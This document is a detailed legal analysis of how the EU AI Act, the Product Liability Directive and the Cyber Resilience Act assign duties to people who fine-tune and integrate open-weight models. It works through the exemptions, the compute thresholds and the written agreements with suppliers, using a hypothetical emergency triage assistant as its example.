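In the middle row, the integrator has duties as a model provider only because it does not know how much compute was used to train the base model. The fallback treats any model whose training compute is unknown as the smallest in its class. Not knowing the figure can therefore add duties but will hardly ever remove them, so a developer that keeps it secret makes its users more likely to become providers.

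A careful integrator can usually avoid the problem, because the fallback applies only if an estimate is impossible. For many large language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training run. Anyone who has the weights can count P. Suppose the base model has 50 billion parameters. The integrator's 5×10²² FLOP stays below one third of the original as long as the original took at least 1.5×10²³ FLOP, and the formula turns that into 500 billion tokens. The guidelines give token counts for several language models with under four billion parameters, and every one of them trained on more than three trillion. A developer is very unlikely to have trained a model of 50 billion parameters on less. The integrator should write this reasoning down, since the Commission expects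 providers to document their assumptions and aim for an error of no more than 30%.

Outside estimates may also help. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10²³ threshold and another 126 that might be above it.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not specify whether to add up the computing from one modifier's successive rounds of training, and the law firm advises keeping a running total. A chain of different modifiers raises a harder problem. If four communities in turn each add a quarter of the original computing, together they have used as much as the first developer, yet none of them has crossed the threshold.

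### Why the duties usually cover only the modification

Under a recital of the Act, a modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. It adds information about what it changed and which new data it used, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only that data. A modifier often knows little about the model beyond its own training run, so requiring it to describe the rest would produce guesswork. The original provider remains responsible for what it released.

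Models with systemic risk are an exception. If the base model had used 3×10²⁵ FLOP, an integrator that spent more than 10²⁵ FLOP modifying it would be the provider of a new model with presumed systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission and take on all the testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security duties for the resulting model. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a change would affect the risks. The rule is sensible because nobody can assess a model's ability to cause widespread damage from the modification alone.

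The clinic group in version A and the firm in version B keep the high-risk duties for the triage *system*, however little training they did.

### Fine-tuning below the threshold

It is unclear who, if anyone, must update the model's documentation after a small fine-tune. Orrick thinks the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible, even though it changed nothing. That is hard to accept for open weights, because the company that trained the base model does not know that a clinic has fine-tuned it on forum posts. It seems more natural to conclude that the model rules require nothing from anyone here, and that the duty to document the change must come from the rules on systems.

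Orrick suggests contracts that require a customer to report its fine-tuning, allow audits and pay for any resulting fines. Such terms could work between two companies, but they fit badly with an open-source licence, which has to let people use and modify the model freely. A volunteer who downloads a model is also unlikely to answer an audit request.

A model's name may also affect who counts as its provider. In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025), the lawyer Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg argue that the Act's rebranding rule for high-risk systems should apply to models by analogy. On their view, a business that offers its staff an existing model as "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider, but could avoid this by using a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT". The Commission's guidelines contain no such rule, and practice seems to differ. In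 *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) describe an IT company that sells chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4 under a new name. The company concluded that it was not a model provider.

The firm in version B puts its name on an assistant, not a model, so it should be safe in this respect. Its case would be weaker if it also published the fine-tuned weights under its own name, which Orrick also thinks could make a modifier the provider.

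### When the duties apply

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also request information, evaluate a model and have it withdrawn from the market, though this does not remove copies already downloaded. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

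Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) suggests, however, that anyone who significantly changes one of these models after August 2025 must comply at once for the modified model. The modifier would then have to document its additions up to two years before the original developer has to document anything. Endal and colleagues regard the point as unsettled.

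### Is computing a good measure?

The one-third test is easy to apply, which matters a lot when thousands of people are fine-tuning models. The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy and may change its approach. It expects few modifiers to meet the criterion now, but more to do so as modifications use more compute.

The amount of computing used to modify a model appears to be a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, review further research on how little it costs to undo safety training by fine-tuning, and cite a survey by Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a finished model. Most of these raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. An integrator can thus make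 a model much more capable while using far less than one third of the original training compute. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so technical protection can only make undoing them more laborious.

An integrator can change a model's behaviour without using any training compute, by giving it a standing instruction or connecting it to a collection of documents. Distillation, which means training a small new model on the answers of a large one, is only partly counted because the guidelines leave out the computing that went into the large model. Hacker and Holweg would presume that the small model has inherited the large one's capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise.

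In principle, the Commission could still treat a fine-tune that uses little compute as significant, because the one-third compute threshold is only "indicative" and the underlying test is a change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its published answers to common questions, however, the Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one third. A company that relied on those answers would have a reasonable defence against a fine.

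Even the underlying test does not fit the triage case well. Suppose the model learned from the forum posts to reassure callers whose arm has gone numb. It can still do as many different tasks, may score as well on general tests, and was never presumed to pose systemic risk. But it has become dangerous in one use, which the rules on high-risk systems are meant to address. The weakness of the compute test therefore matters less for versions A and B than it first appears. It matters more for version C, where the system may have no identifiable provider either.

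Endal and colleagues describe two ways to proceed until the Commission gives clearer guidance. A cautious modifier keeps records of every change as if it were a provider. A more pragmatic one does so only when a change clearly alters the model's behaviour or risks, or reaches the compute threshold. The cautious approach adds very little work for the integrator of a triage system, who needs the same records to explain how the assistant works.

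### Proposals for regulating fine-tuning

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a second test called consequence scanning. The modifier would identify what could go wrong because of the change and who would be harmed, using a method engineers developed to find possible product failures. If the scan revealed a major risk, the modifier would become a provider regardless of how much computing it used. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the test, but using hate speech or heavily biased data would not.

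They also want a level of duty between a provider's full duties and none. Someone who makes a substantial change would have to evaluate its risks before release, in proportion to the change. For minor changes, an internal analysis and some documentation would be enough, and ordinary liability law would still apply. Developers could deposit an unmodified copy of each model in a voluntary repository, so that investigators could check after an accident whether the original had the same fault. A developer that deposited nothing would have to show that its model was not to blame.

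In the triage case, investigators could use the repository to run the stroke call through the base model, then the model with the adapter, then the fine-tuned version, and see where the bad ranking first appears. With open weights, anyone who kept the files for each version can already do this.

The scan is less convincing. An integrator that trains on forum posts should foresee bad medical advice, and would probably become a model provider under this proposal. But accidental damage to safety training is hard to foresee, and a small team working through a list of possible consequences may well miss it. Hacker and Holweg considered requiring everyone to test every fine-tune properly, which would solve that problem, but decided it would overburden small companies. They also respond to the Commission's April 2025 draft, which had a lower threshold for general-purpose models and an extra rule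 for modifications that push a model's total compute past 10²⁵ FLOP. The final guidelines dropped the extra rule. Someone who adds 2×10²⁴ FLOP to a model that used 9×10²⁴ therefore takes the total past the systemic-risk figure while adding less than one third of the original compute.

Williams and colleagues are more reluctant to regulate people who fine-tune models, because there are very many of them, most have few resources, and some would ignore the rules or give up fine-tuning. The researchers would start with voluntary guidance and require the original developers to anticipate how others might modify their models. They would also have regulators monitor whether modified models cause harm. The researchers found surprisingly few verifiable examples of such harm.

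If that turned out not to be enough, they would regulate a modifier only when the original model is regulated and one of two other conditions holds. Either the modifier knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or it has other reason to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable, for example because the original developer warned against that kind of change. The modifier would have to register, then show either that the change had not raised the risk too far or that it had put effective protections in place.

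This filter is fairer to hobbyists than a strict rule would be. The volunteer who made the adapter did not knowingly damage anything and would probably be left alone. The main recommendation, however, is weakest for open-weight models. Developers can monitor customers who fine-tune through an online service and block certain changes, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many such measures would be impractical once the weights are public. The company behind the base model could test how easily its safeguards fail before releasing the weights, but could do little afterwards.

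*Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) approaches fine-tuning as a question of compensation. Zhang thinks fine-tuning should count as rebuilding what a model can do, whereas courts and legislators tend to treat it as ordinary use. Whoever controls the fine-tuning would owe a duty of care throughout the process, be separately responsible for the data, and be liable for new capabilities that a reasonable person could have foreseen. They would also have to disclose risks and keep records. Zhang thinks the EU has begun to move in this direction with its rules on substantial modification, while China's rules on generative AI still lack a specific way of assigning responsibility to fine-tuners.

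The duty to keep records would help patients find out what went wrong. The control test is harder to apply when several people have fine-tuned the same model, as the adapter's author and the integrator have here, because the harm may come from the combination of their changes. An anonymous volunteer will not carry out a continuing duty of care to strangers, and a claimant cannot sue someone whose name nobody knows.

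The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation, has drafted a template bill for US states that would treat developers of frontier models as product manufacturers, except where a third party has "substantially altered" the model. Under such a law, a court would have to decide how much fine-tuning counts as substantial before deciding whether the developer is liable.

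## What the open-source exemptions cover and where they end

Almost every part of the triage assistant is free to download, and three EU laws treat free and open-source work more leniently than paid products. The AI Act lifts some duties from people who publish models, tools or systems openly. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and for software that users run themselves, but largely exempts open-source software that earns its publisher nothing. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*,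 manufacturers have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026 and must meet the main requirements from 11 December 2027.

| Law | What is exempt | Condition | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(12) | AI systems, from the whole Act | Free and open-source licence; no monetisation; not high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties | Every duty for systems of those three kinds |
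| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Makers of tools and components for high-risk systems, from giving the provider written information and help | Free and open-source licence; no monetisation; not a general-purpose model | Voluntary documentation, which the Act encourages |
| AI Act, Article 53(2) | Model providers, from documenting the model for the AI Office and for integrators | Free and open-source licence; no monetisation; weights, architecture and usage information public; no systemic risk | Copyright policy, public summary of training content, cooperation with authorities |
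| AI Act, Article 54(6) | Model providers outside the EU, from appointing a representative there | Same as for Article 53(2) | Same as for Article 53(2) |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 2(2) | Open-source software, from strict liability | Developed or supplied outside a commercial activity | Liability of a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product; other claims under national law |
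| Cyber Resilience Act | Open-source software, from the manufacturer's security duties | Public source code, free licence, no monetisation | Lighter duties for some organisations that support the software; full duties for whoever builds it into a product on the market |

Article 2(12) is the most broadly worded of the exemptions but has the least effect. Osborne (2025) observes in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that it covers only systems with minimal or no risk, such as spam filters, whose providers have no obligations under the Act anyway. Osborne wrote before the 2026 amendments, so anyone relying on Articles 2(12), 25(4) or 54(6) should check the current wording.

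### Why lawmakers made the exemptions

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give two reasons for the open-source exemptions, both taken from the AI Act's recitals. Open releases contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and a provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already supplied much of the transparency that the documentation duties are meant to achieve. Weights reveal little about the training data or whether the training respected copyright, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

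The transparency argument is only partly convincing for integrators. To qualify for the exemption, the company behind the base model must publish at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system. But it no longer has to keep that information good enough for integrators to meet their own obligations, which is what the clinic group in version A needs.

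Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, cites estimates of open source's economic value. A study for the Commission estimated that open source contributed between €65 billion and €95 billion to the European economy in 2018. Researchers at Harvard Business School estimated that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist. Both estimates concern ordinary software, which a skilled user can read and repair. Faults in model weights are much harder to find, so these estimates are weak evidence about the benefits or risks of open models.

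Kazeeva found that negotiators added the exemption for AI systems late, in the provisional agreement of December 2023. This may explain why the Act never defines an "AI system released under a free and open-source licence". Kazeeva fears that the lack of a definition encourages companies to build systems that are only somewhat open.

The Product Liability Directive's drafters wanted to avoid hampering innovation and research. The dispute over the Cyber Resilience Act concerned the term "commercial activity". Fermigier (2026) recalls in *Cyber Resilience Act* that open-source developers had been alarmed since the first proposal in 2022. In Fermigier's view, the final law and the Commission's later guidance settled the matter in favour of individual contributors and projects that make no money.

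### Which licences pass

The AI Act requires a licence that grants four rights, and a model whose licence lacks any one of them loses the exemption. The European Commission reads them as follows:

- **Access.** Anyone can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for safety reasons, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
- **Use.** The provider does not charge for use or restrict it through intellectual property rights, except to require credit and similar terms for copies.
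- **Modification.** Anyone may change the model without payment or other restrictions.
- **Distribution.** Anyone may pass on the original or a changed version. A licence may require the same terms for changed versions, but it may also let people release them under proprietary ones.

A licence does not qualify for the open-source exemptions if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires an extra licence above a certain number of users or a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A licence that bars people in the EU, as some developers' terms may, would presumably not qualify either.

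The Commission accepts some safety restrictions in open-source licences. They must apply to areas where using the model would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, be proportionate to that risk, and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly single anyone out. A clause forbidding unsupervised emergency triage would have a good chance of passing. A clause allowing hospitals to use the model for triage only if they bought a medical licence would fail, because it makes permission depend on payment without reducing the risk. If the base model's licence contained the first clause, its developer could keep the exemption and the integrator would be in breach of the licence.

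Many open-source developers would reject both clauses. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. According to Kazeeva, it requires that anyone be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition for software, saw no need for licences to forbid acts that are already crimes.

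The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI is in some respects stricter than the AI Act's exemption. It requires the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A company can therefore publish a model that qualifies for the exemption but is not open source by the Initiative's standard.

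The other two laws' definitions of open-source software refer to source code and do not mention weights. The Product Liability Directive's recitals describe software "whereby the source code is openly shared". The Cyber Resilience Act's definition is similar, and the guidance of July 2026 requires the code to be public, not just available to paying customers. A company that releases weights but keeps its training code secret may meet the AI Act's condition and still fail the other two, if a court decides that the training code is the model's source code. A court could also decide that weights are data and not software at all, so an integrator cannot tell from the licence whether the exemptions apply.

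### What counts as payment

Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, the AI Act's exemptions do not cover components that someone provides for a price or otherwise monetises. Uploading a component to an open repository is not in itself monetisation. The European Commission's guidelines apply this to models and treat the following as payment:

- a dual licence, free for academics but paid for business or large-scale use;
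- paid support without which the model would not work or be accessible;
- compulsory purchase of support, training or maintenance;
- hosting only on the provider's own platform, if users must pay for access or see paid advertisements.

A company can keep the exemption while selling optional services or premium versions with extra features, as long as the model itself stays free and open. It can, for example, let everyone download its weights and charge customers who would rather not run the model themselves. It would lose the exemption if its paid platform were the only place to use the model.

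Requiring personal data in return for a model generally counts as payment. Recital 103 makes an exception for data that the provider uses only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. The Commission's guidelines narrow this to processing strictly for the model's security and without commercial gain. A developer that collects personal data only to keep a model working with new software would satisfy the recital but not the guidelines. The recital carries more weight in court, but the Commission enforces the rules on models, so a cautious developer would follow the guidelines.

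Transactions between microenterprises, which in EU law have fewer than ten staff, do not count as monetisation. A two-person company could sell a component to another two-person company and keep the exemption, but it would lose the exemption if it sold the same component to a firm with 20 employees.

The guidelines treat optional paid support as harmless, but they cover only general-purpose models. For other components there is only the recital, which counts paid technical support "related to the AI component" as a form of monetisation. If one of the volunteers behind the agent framework charges clinics to help install it, that volunteer could lose the exemption in Article 25(4) on a literal reading of the recital. There is no good reason to treat a small toolmaker more harshly than a model company, and a court would probably try to avoid that result.

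The Cyber Resilience Act is more lenient about support. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that under the July guidance, selling consultancy or training separately does not place free software on the market. Neither does a donation link, even if donations exceed costs, unless the donations are in practice a price for the software or some of its functions. That would be hard to deny if a project gave security updates only to donors.

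### Giving weights away to win customers

Suppose the company behind the base model publishes the weights for free under a licence that passes the test. It also sells a hosted version, and many of its customers try the free weights first. The three laws apply slightly different criteria to this arrangement, and each can be read leniently or strictly.

The company uses the free release to attract business, so it can hardly deny that it is the model's provider. It loses the exemptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the AI Act if it monetises the model. On the strict reading it does, because Recital 103 includes money earned through related services and through a software platform. On the lenient reading it does not, because the hosted version is an optional extra, which the Commission's guidelines allow. The lenient reading is more likely to prevail while the Commission enforces the Act. The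 difference matters relatively little, since the exemptions remove only the documentation duties and the need to appoint a representative. If the strict reading prevailed, integrators would gain a right to proper documentation.

Under the Product Liability Directive, the answer decides whether the company can owe the stroke patient compensation at all. The lenient reading relies on Recital 14, under which providing open-source software on open repositories is not supply on the market unless done in the course of a commercial activity. The recital gives two cases in which the directive should apply, supply for a price and supply in exchange for personal data, and the company asks for neither.

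The strict reading treats those two cases as examples, not a complete list. The directive defines supply on the market to include free supply if it is commercial. Recital 26 mentions products that companies give away in a sponsoring campaign, because such gifts still have "an economic or business character". A free model meant to attract paying customers looks a lot like such a gift. Recital 14 also treats supply by non-profit organisations as generally outside business, and singling them out would be odd if every free release were outside it.

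The strict reading seems stronger for a company that designed its release to create demand, while the lenient one fits better for a company that publishes an old research model and sells nothing related to it. The Commission states that its guidelines on models do not apply to liability law, so they do not support either reading. In either case, the integrator is responsible for a free component that it builds into a commercial product.

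The July guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act favours the company. Orrick reports that software provided free is normally not on the market, even if it is a "community version" whose code is almost identical to a paid edition. The strict reading relies on another part of the guidance, under which free software is on the market if its publisher uses it to monetise other products or services. Much depends on how closely the free software is linked to what the publisher sells. A free app with a button for buying extra capacity would probably be on the market, while free weights that only made the company better known probably would not be.

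A company that sells one edition and gives another away would normally have the lighter duties of an open-source software steward for the free one, but Fermigier doubts that the Act's text allows this. The English version defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to bar anyone who manufactures anything. The French version seems to bar only the manufacturer of the same product, which this company is. All the language versions have equal force, and the guidance is more generous than either. The company's claim to the lighter duties therefore depends on non-binding guidance that the Commission can revise.

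The same upload could therefore count as on the market under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act, while its status under product liability law is disputed. An integrator that wants the company to share the risk should ask for a contract, perhaps as a condition of buying the hosted version, rather than rely on a court to find that the free release was commercial.

### Where openness gives no cover

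The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover a system that someone places on the market or puts into service as high-risk. The firm in version B could publish all its code and fine-tuned weights, and its triage assistant would still have to meet the high-risk requirements. Osborne warns open-source developers that these requirements go well beyond their usual practice.

Two transparency duties apply to openly licensed systems, even free ones. Providers of systems that talk to people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way.

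Under the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse the provider of a model with systemic risk from its duties. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* compares five duties of model providers. Two of them, the copyright policy and the training summary, apply to ordinary open models, and all five apply to open models with systemic risk. The base model is below the computing threshold for systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, so a provider could lose the exemption after release without changing anything.

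Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices has covered "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, and the European Commission announced its start that month in a notice, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

If someone fine-tunes an open-weight image model to undress people in photographs, wraps it in a simple app and publishes everything under a permissive licence, the Article 2(12) exemption does not protect them. The licence grants all four rights and nobody pays, but the exemption excludes systems that fall under the Act's prohibitions. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million, and more for companies with a very large turnover.

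A hobbyist might still argue that an app with no business behind it was never on the market. That argument depends on the absence of commercial activity, not the licence, so a company offering the same app could not use it. The position of someone who published only the fine-tuned weights is less clear, because the Act's prohibitions concern AI systems and weights alone are not a system.

### The exemptions applied to the triage assistant

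The table assumes that the company, the adapter's author and the framework's volunteers chose licences that pass the test, and that only the company sells anything.

| Contributor | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model company | Exempt from documentation and from appointing a representative | Disputed, because free weights bring in customers | Probably exempt as manufacturer of the free version |
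| Adapter's author | Exempt from helping the integrator | Excluded | Outside |
| Framework volunteers | Exempt from helping the integrator | Excluded | Outside |
| Scraper of forum posts | Exempt only with a valid licence | Probably outside, since information is not a product | Probably outside, since posts are not software |
| Repository | Not the provider of files it hosts | Not their manufacturer | Not their manufacturer |
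| Clinic group (A) | No exemption | No exemption | Probably outside, since it supplies the assistant to nobody |
| Firm (B) | No exemption | No exemption, since it charges | No exemption, unless another limit of the Act applies |
| Community (C) | No exemption for a triage system, though it may never have been on the market | Excluded if the build is truly non-commercial | Outside on the same condition |

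The adapter's author falls under Article 25(4) because a small set of extra weights is a component, not a general-purpose model. But the exemption depends on the licence. Without one, nobody else has the four rights, and the integrator may not have permission to use the adapter.

The Cyber Resilience Act guidance distinguishes volunteers who only contribute code to the framework from maintainers, who publish it and control its releases. Orrick reports that contributors are not responsible for the software. The maintainers could be, but they fall outside the Act because they are private individuals giving the software away. A maintainer who started selling the framework would become its manufacturer.

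Arguing that a publicly funded health service is not a business would not help the clinic group under the Product Liability Directive, because Recital 26 includes products made for "a service financed by public funds". The firm in version B has better arguments under the Cyber Resilience Act, which does not apply to medical devices and, in the Commission's view, does not normally cover software that customers only use remotely. If the assistant is a medical device or runs entirely on the firm's servers, the firm may have no duties under that Act.

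In version C the community could lose its protection by accident. Suppose its members let anyone use the build on condition that it sends them recordings of calls to train a better version. Nobody pays or makes a profit. But the recordings are personal data, and the members use them to improve the assistant's medical judgement rather than its security, compatibility or interoperability. Under Recital 14 of the directive, this counts as supplying the software commercially, and the members could face strict liability for the stroke patient's loss.

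## Showing conformity when the parts come without documentation

The open-source exemptions excuse most of the people who made the triage assistant's parts from explaining them, but they do not reduce the documentation that the assistant's provider must write. Before the clinic group in version A uses the assistant, or the firm in version B sells it, the provider must show in writing that the assistant meets the high-risk requirements. Some of the facts the provider needs are known only to people who have not signed any agreement.

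### What the file contains

*Annex IV*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, is the official list of required documentation. It has nine parts: a general description, an account of how the provider built the system, its capabilities and limits, the choice of performance measures, the risk management system, later changes, the technical standards applied, the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring the system in use. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, which is an obstacle for an online community whose members use pseudonyms.

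The table sorts the main requirements by who holds the facts.

| Requirement | What the integrator can supply | What only upstream contributors know |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Hazards of telephone triage, foreseeable misuse, countermeasures | Which risks the makers of the model and adapter found, tested for and reduced |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Quality checks on the forum posts | Contents and checks of the base model's and adapter's training data; how the scraper chose the posts |
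| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Design, versions, how the parts fit together, test reports | How others trained and tested the parts |
| Logs (Article 12) | Everything, if all parts run on its own machines | Logs of any part that runs on someone else's server |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Who reviews rankings, when, and with what power to overrule | Known error patterns that reviewers should watch for |
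| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Results for the finished assistant, by group of callers | Known weaknesses, what triggers them, later fixes |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Its own procedures and division of responsibilities | Little, apart from notice of updates |

An integrator that downloads its parts can keep logs more easily than one that rents them. The clinic group can record everything its own copy of the model does, whereas someone using a model through a company's online service typically cannot see the logs on the company's side.

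Data governance is the hardest requirement to meet. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. An integrator could argue that this covers only the data it used itself, which here means the forum posts. Annex IV gives some support for this reading. It requires the provider to explain how it used and modified pre-trained parts from third parties, but requires the origin of training data only "where relevant". On a stricter reading, Article 10 covers every dataset used to train the model, and hardly anyone could then build a high-risk system on a general-purpose model. The narrower reading is more workable, but no court has confirmed it. The next section discusses whether the scraped posts were lawful to use.

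Under the Omnibus text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, smaller firms may present the Annex IV material on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and outside assessors must accept. Small and medium-sized firms may also simplify parts of their quality management, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises, so a clinic group made up of several linked companies might not qualify. If the assistant is also a medical device, the provider writes one file for both laws, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 11*. These provisions do not give a firm of 20 people any information about the base model's training data.

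### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully.

The duty binds both sides, so an integrator without an agreement may itself be in breach. The Omnibus added AI models to the list by name and made breaches punishable by fines. This was deliberate, since *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. The paragraph applies with the other high-risk rules, from December 2027 at the earliest.

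The exemption for openly licensed tools and components means that the framework's volunteers and the adapter's author owe the integrator nothing. It does not cover general-purpose models, so the company behind the base model seems to owe the integrator an agreement, even though it released the weights for free.

The distinction between a component and a model can have odd results. If the adapter's author had merged the extra weights into the base model and uploaded the result, as is common, the upload would have been a complete general-purpose model. Read literally, the Act would then require a hobbyist who did this to have a written agreement with every clinic that built on the model, even though the one-third test would not make the hobbyist the model's provider. The hobbyist's best defence would be that the Act does not cover people who publish outside any commercial activity.

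### The conflict with Article 53(2)

Article 53(2) exempts the base model company from documenting its model for integrators (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 53*). But Article 25(4) apparently requires the same company to agree in writing on what information it will give them.

Articles 25(4) and 53 are easier to reconcile if they impose separate duties. Article 53(1)(b) requires a standing document for all integrators, while Article 25(4) requires an agreement with the particular integrator that builds a high-risk system. An open release would remove the first duty but not the second. If Article 53(2) prevailed over Article 25(4) instead, the words in Article 25(4) that deny the exemption to general-purpose models would have almost no effect on open models, yet lawmakers repeated those words when they rewrote the paragraph in 2026.

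That reading fits the wording best but is hard to apply. If 400 clinics download the weights, the company must make agreements with 400 organisations it has never heard of. The company is outside the EU and, because its model is open, need not have a representative there to receive the requests. A cautious company might stop publishing its weights to avoid these obligations.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), the companion to the CERRE paper on modified systems, proposes a narrower rule under which Article 25(4) would bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Schnurr argues that duties designed for high-risk systems would otherwise spread into the general market for digital services and bind suppliers that do not know where their products end up. Suppliers could also exclude high-risk use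 in their terms, but this would not protect a supplier that had knowingly accepted such use, for example by marketing its product for that purpose.

Under this proposal, a company that publishes free weights would owe cooperation to a clinic that signs a contract for help with its triage system, but nothing to a clinic that only downloads the weights. That would largely remove the conflict. However, Article 25(4) does not mention an existing contract. It requires the parties to make an agreement, which suggests that they may not have one yet. Schnurr recommends that future guidance adopt the limit.

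The choice of reading matters less to the patient than to the lawyers. Under the literal reading, the integrator has a right it can barely enforce and may be fined for lacking an agreement it could not obtain. Under Schnurr's reading, the integrator complies with Article 25(4) but still knows nothing about the training data.

### Can a download count as an agreement?

An open-source licence is a written text, but it usually sets out what the user may do and disclaims the author's liability. It does not specify any information or assistance, so it does not meet the requirements of Article 25(4). It may not be an agreement either. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that lawyers treat such licences as one-sided grants of permission, which need no consent from the user. They add that US courts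 have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. European courts might decide differently, but a provider should not rely on that.

A model company could solve this with a standing offer. It would publish its documentation for a named version of the model, and short terms that anyone building a high-risk system can accept by giving a name and address. The terms would say where to report a fault and how the company announces changes. This would not cost much, since Schnurr regards public disclosure as suitable for sharing general, non-sensitive information. The offer would still fall short if the published information did not give the integrator enough to comply, because Schnurr thinks the parties can define the form of cooperation but cannot waive it.

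Without such an offer, the integrator can try to buy a contract. The firm in version B could pay the model company for support, or get the model from a cloud provider that agrees to supply the information. Schnurr recommends using such contracts to pass information along the chain. Each supplier would be responsible for obtaining what it needs from its own suppliers, so the integrator would deal only with companies it knows. This works for an integrator that buys a nearly finished product. The triage integrator chose the model, adapter and framework itself, and has no intermediary between itself and the people who made them.

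A good contract would require the supplier to report updates and newly found weaknesses without being asked, because the integrator cannot ask about something it does not know exists. It would also let the integrator ask specific questions, especially after an incident. Facts too sensitive to share, such as security flaws, could go to a trusted third party that checks them and reports the result. These terms matter most after harm. A provider must report and investigate serious incidents, but Schnurr points out that the incident rules place no matching duty on its suppliers, so any help from them depends on Article 25(4).

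Tools that an agent finds while running are a further problem. If the assistant looks up a symptom on a public website during a call, the site's owner has supplied a service without knowing it. Free websites rarely have open-source licences, so the open-source exemption usually does not apply, and the owner and the integrator cannot sign an agreement during the call. The integrator can avoid the problem by limiting the assistant to a fixed list of sources.

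Under Article 25(4), the AI Office may develop voluntary model terms for these agreements and must publish any it develops free of charge. The version of the article on the European Commission's site in late November 2026 still did not require the Office to develop them, and by early December there was no sign of any published terms. The Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is for public bodies that buy a finished system, so it would not suit a clinic's agreement with a component supplier. It is also a working document that does not state the Commission's official position.

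Schnurr suggests starting from the documentation template in the code of practice for general-purpose models and adding whatever the high-risk rules require. An integrator can use that template now as a list of questions to send to the model company.

### How much documentation is missing

Many open models come with a model card, a page on which the publisher describes the model, its training and its limits. Studies disagree about how many have one. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (March 2025) found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covered about two million models that August, found a card for 67%, with a median length of about 238 words. The two studies probably counted different things, but even by the higher count, about a third of models had no card.

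Popular models do better on paper. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

| What the 500 most-downloaded models had | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 106 | 21.2% |

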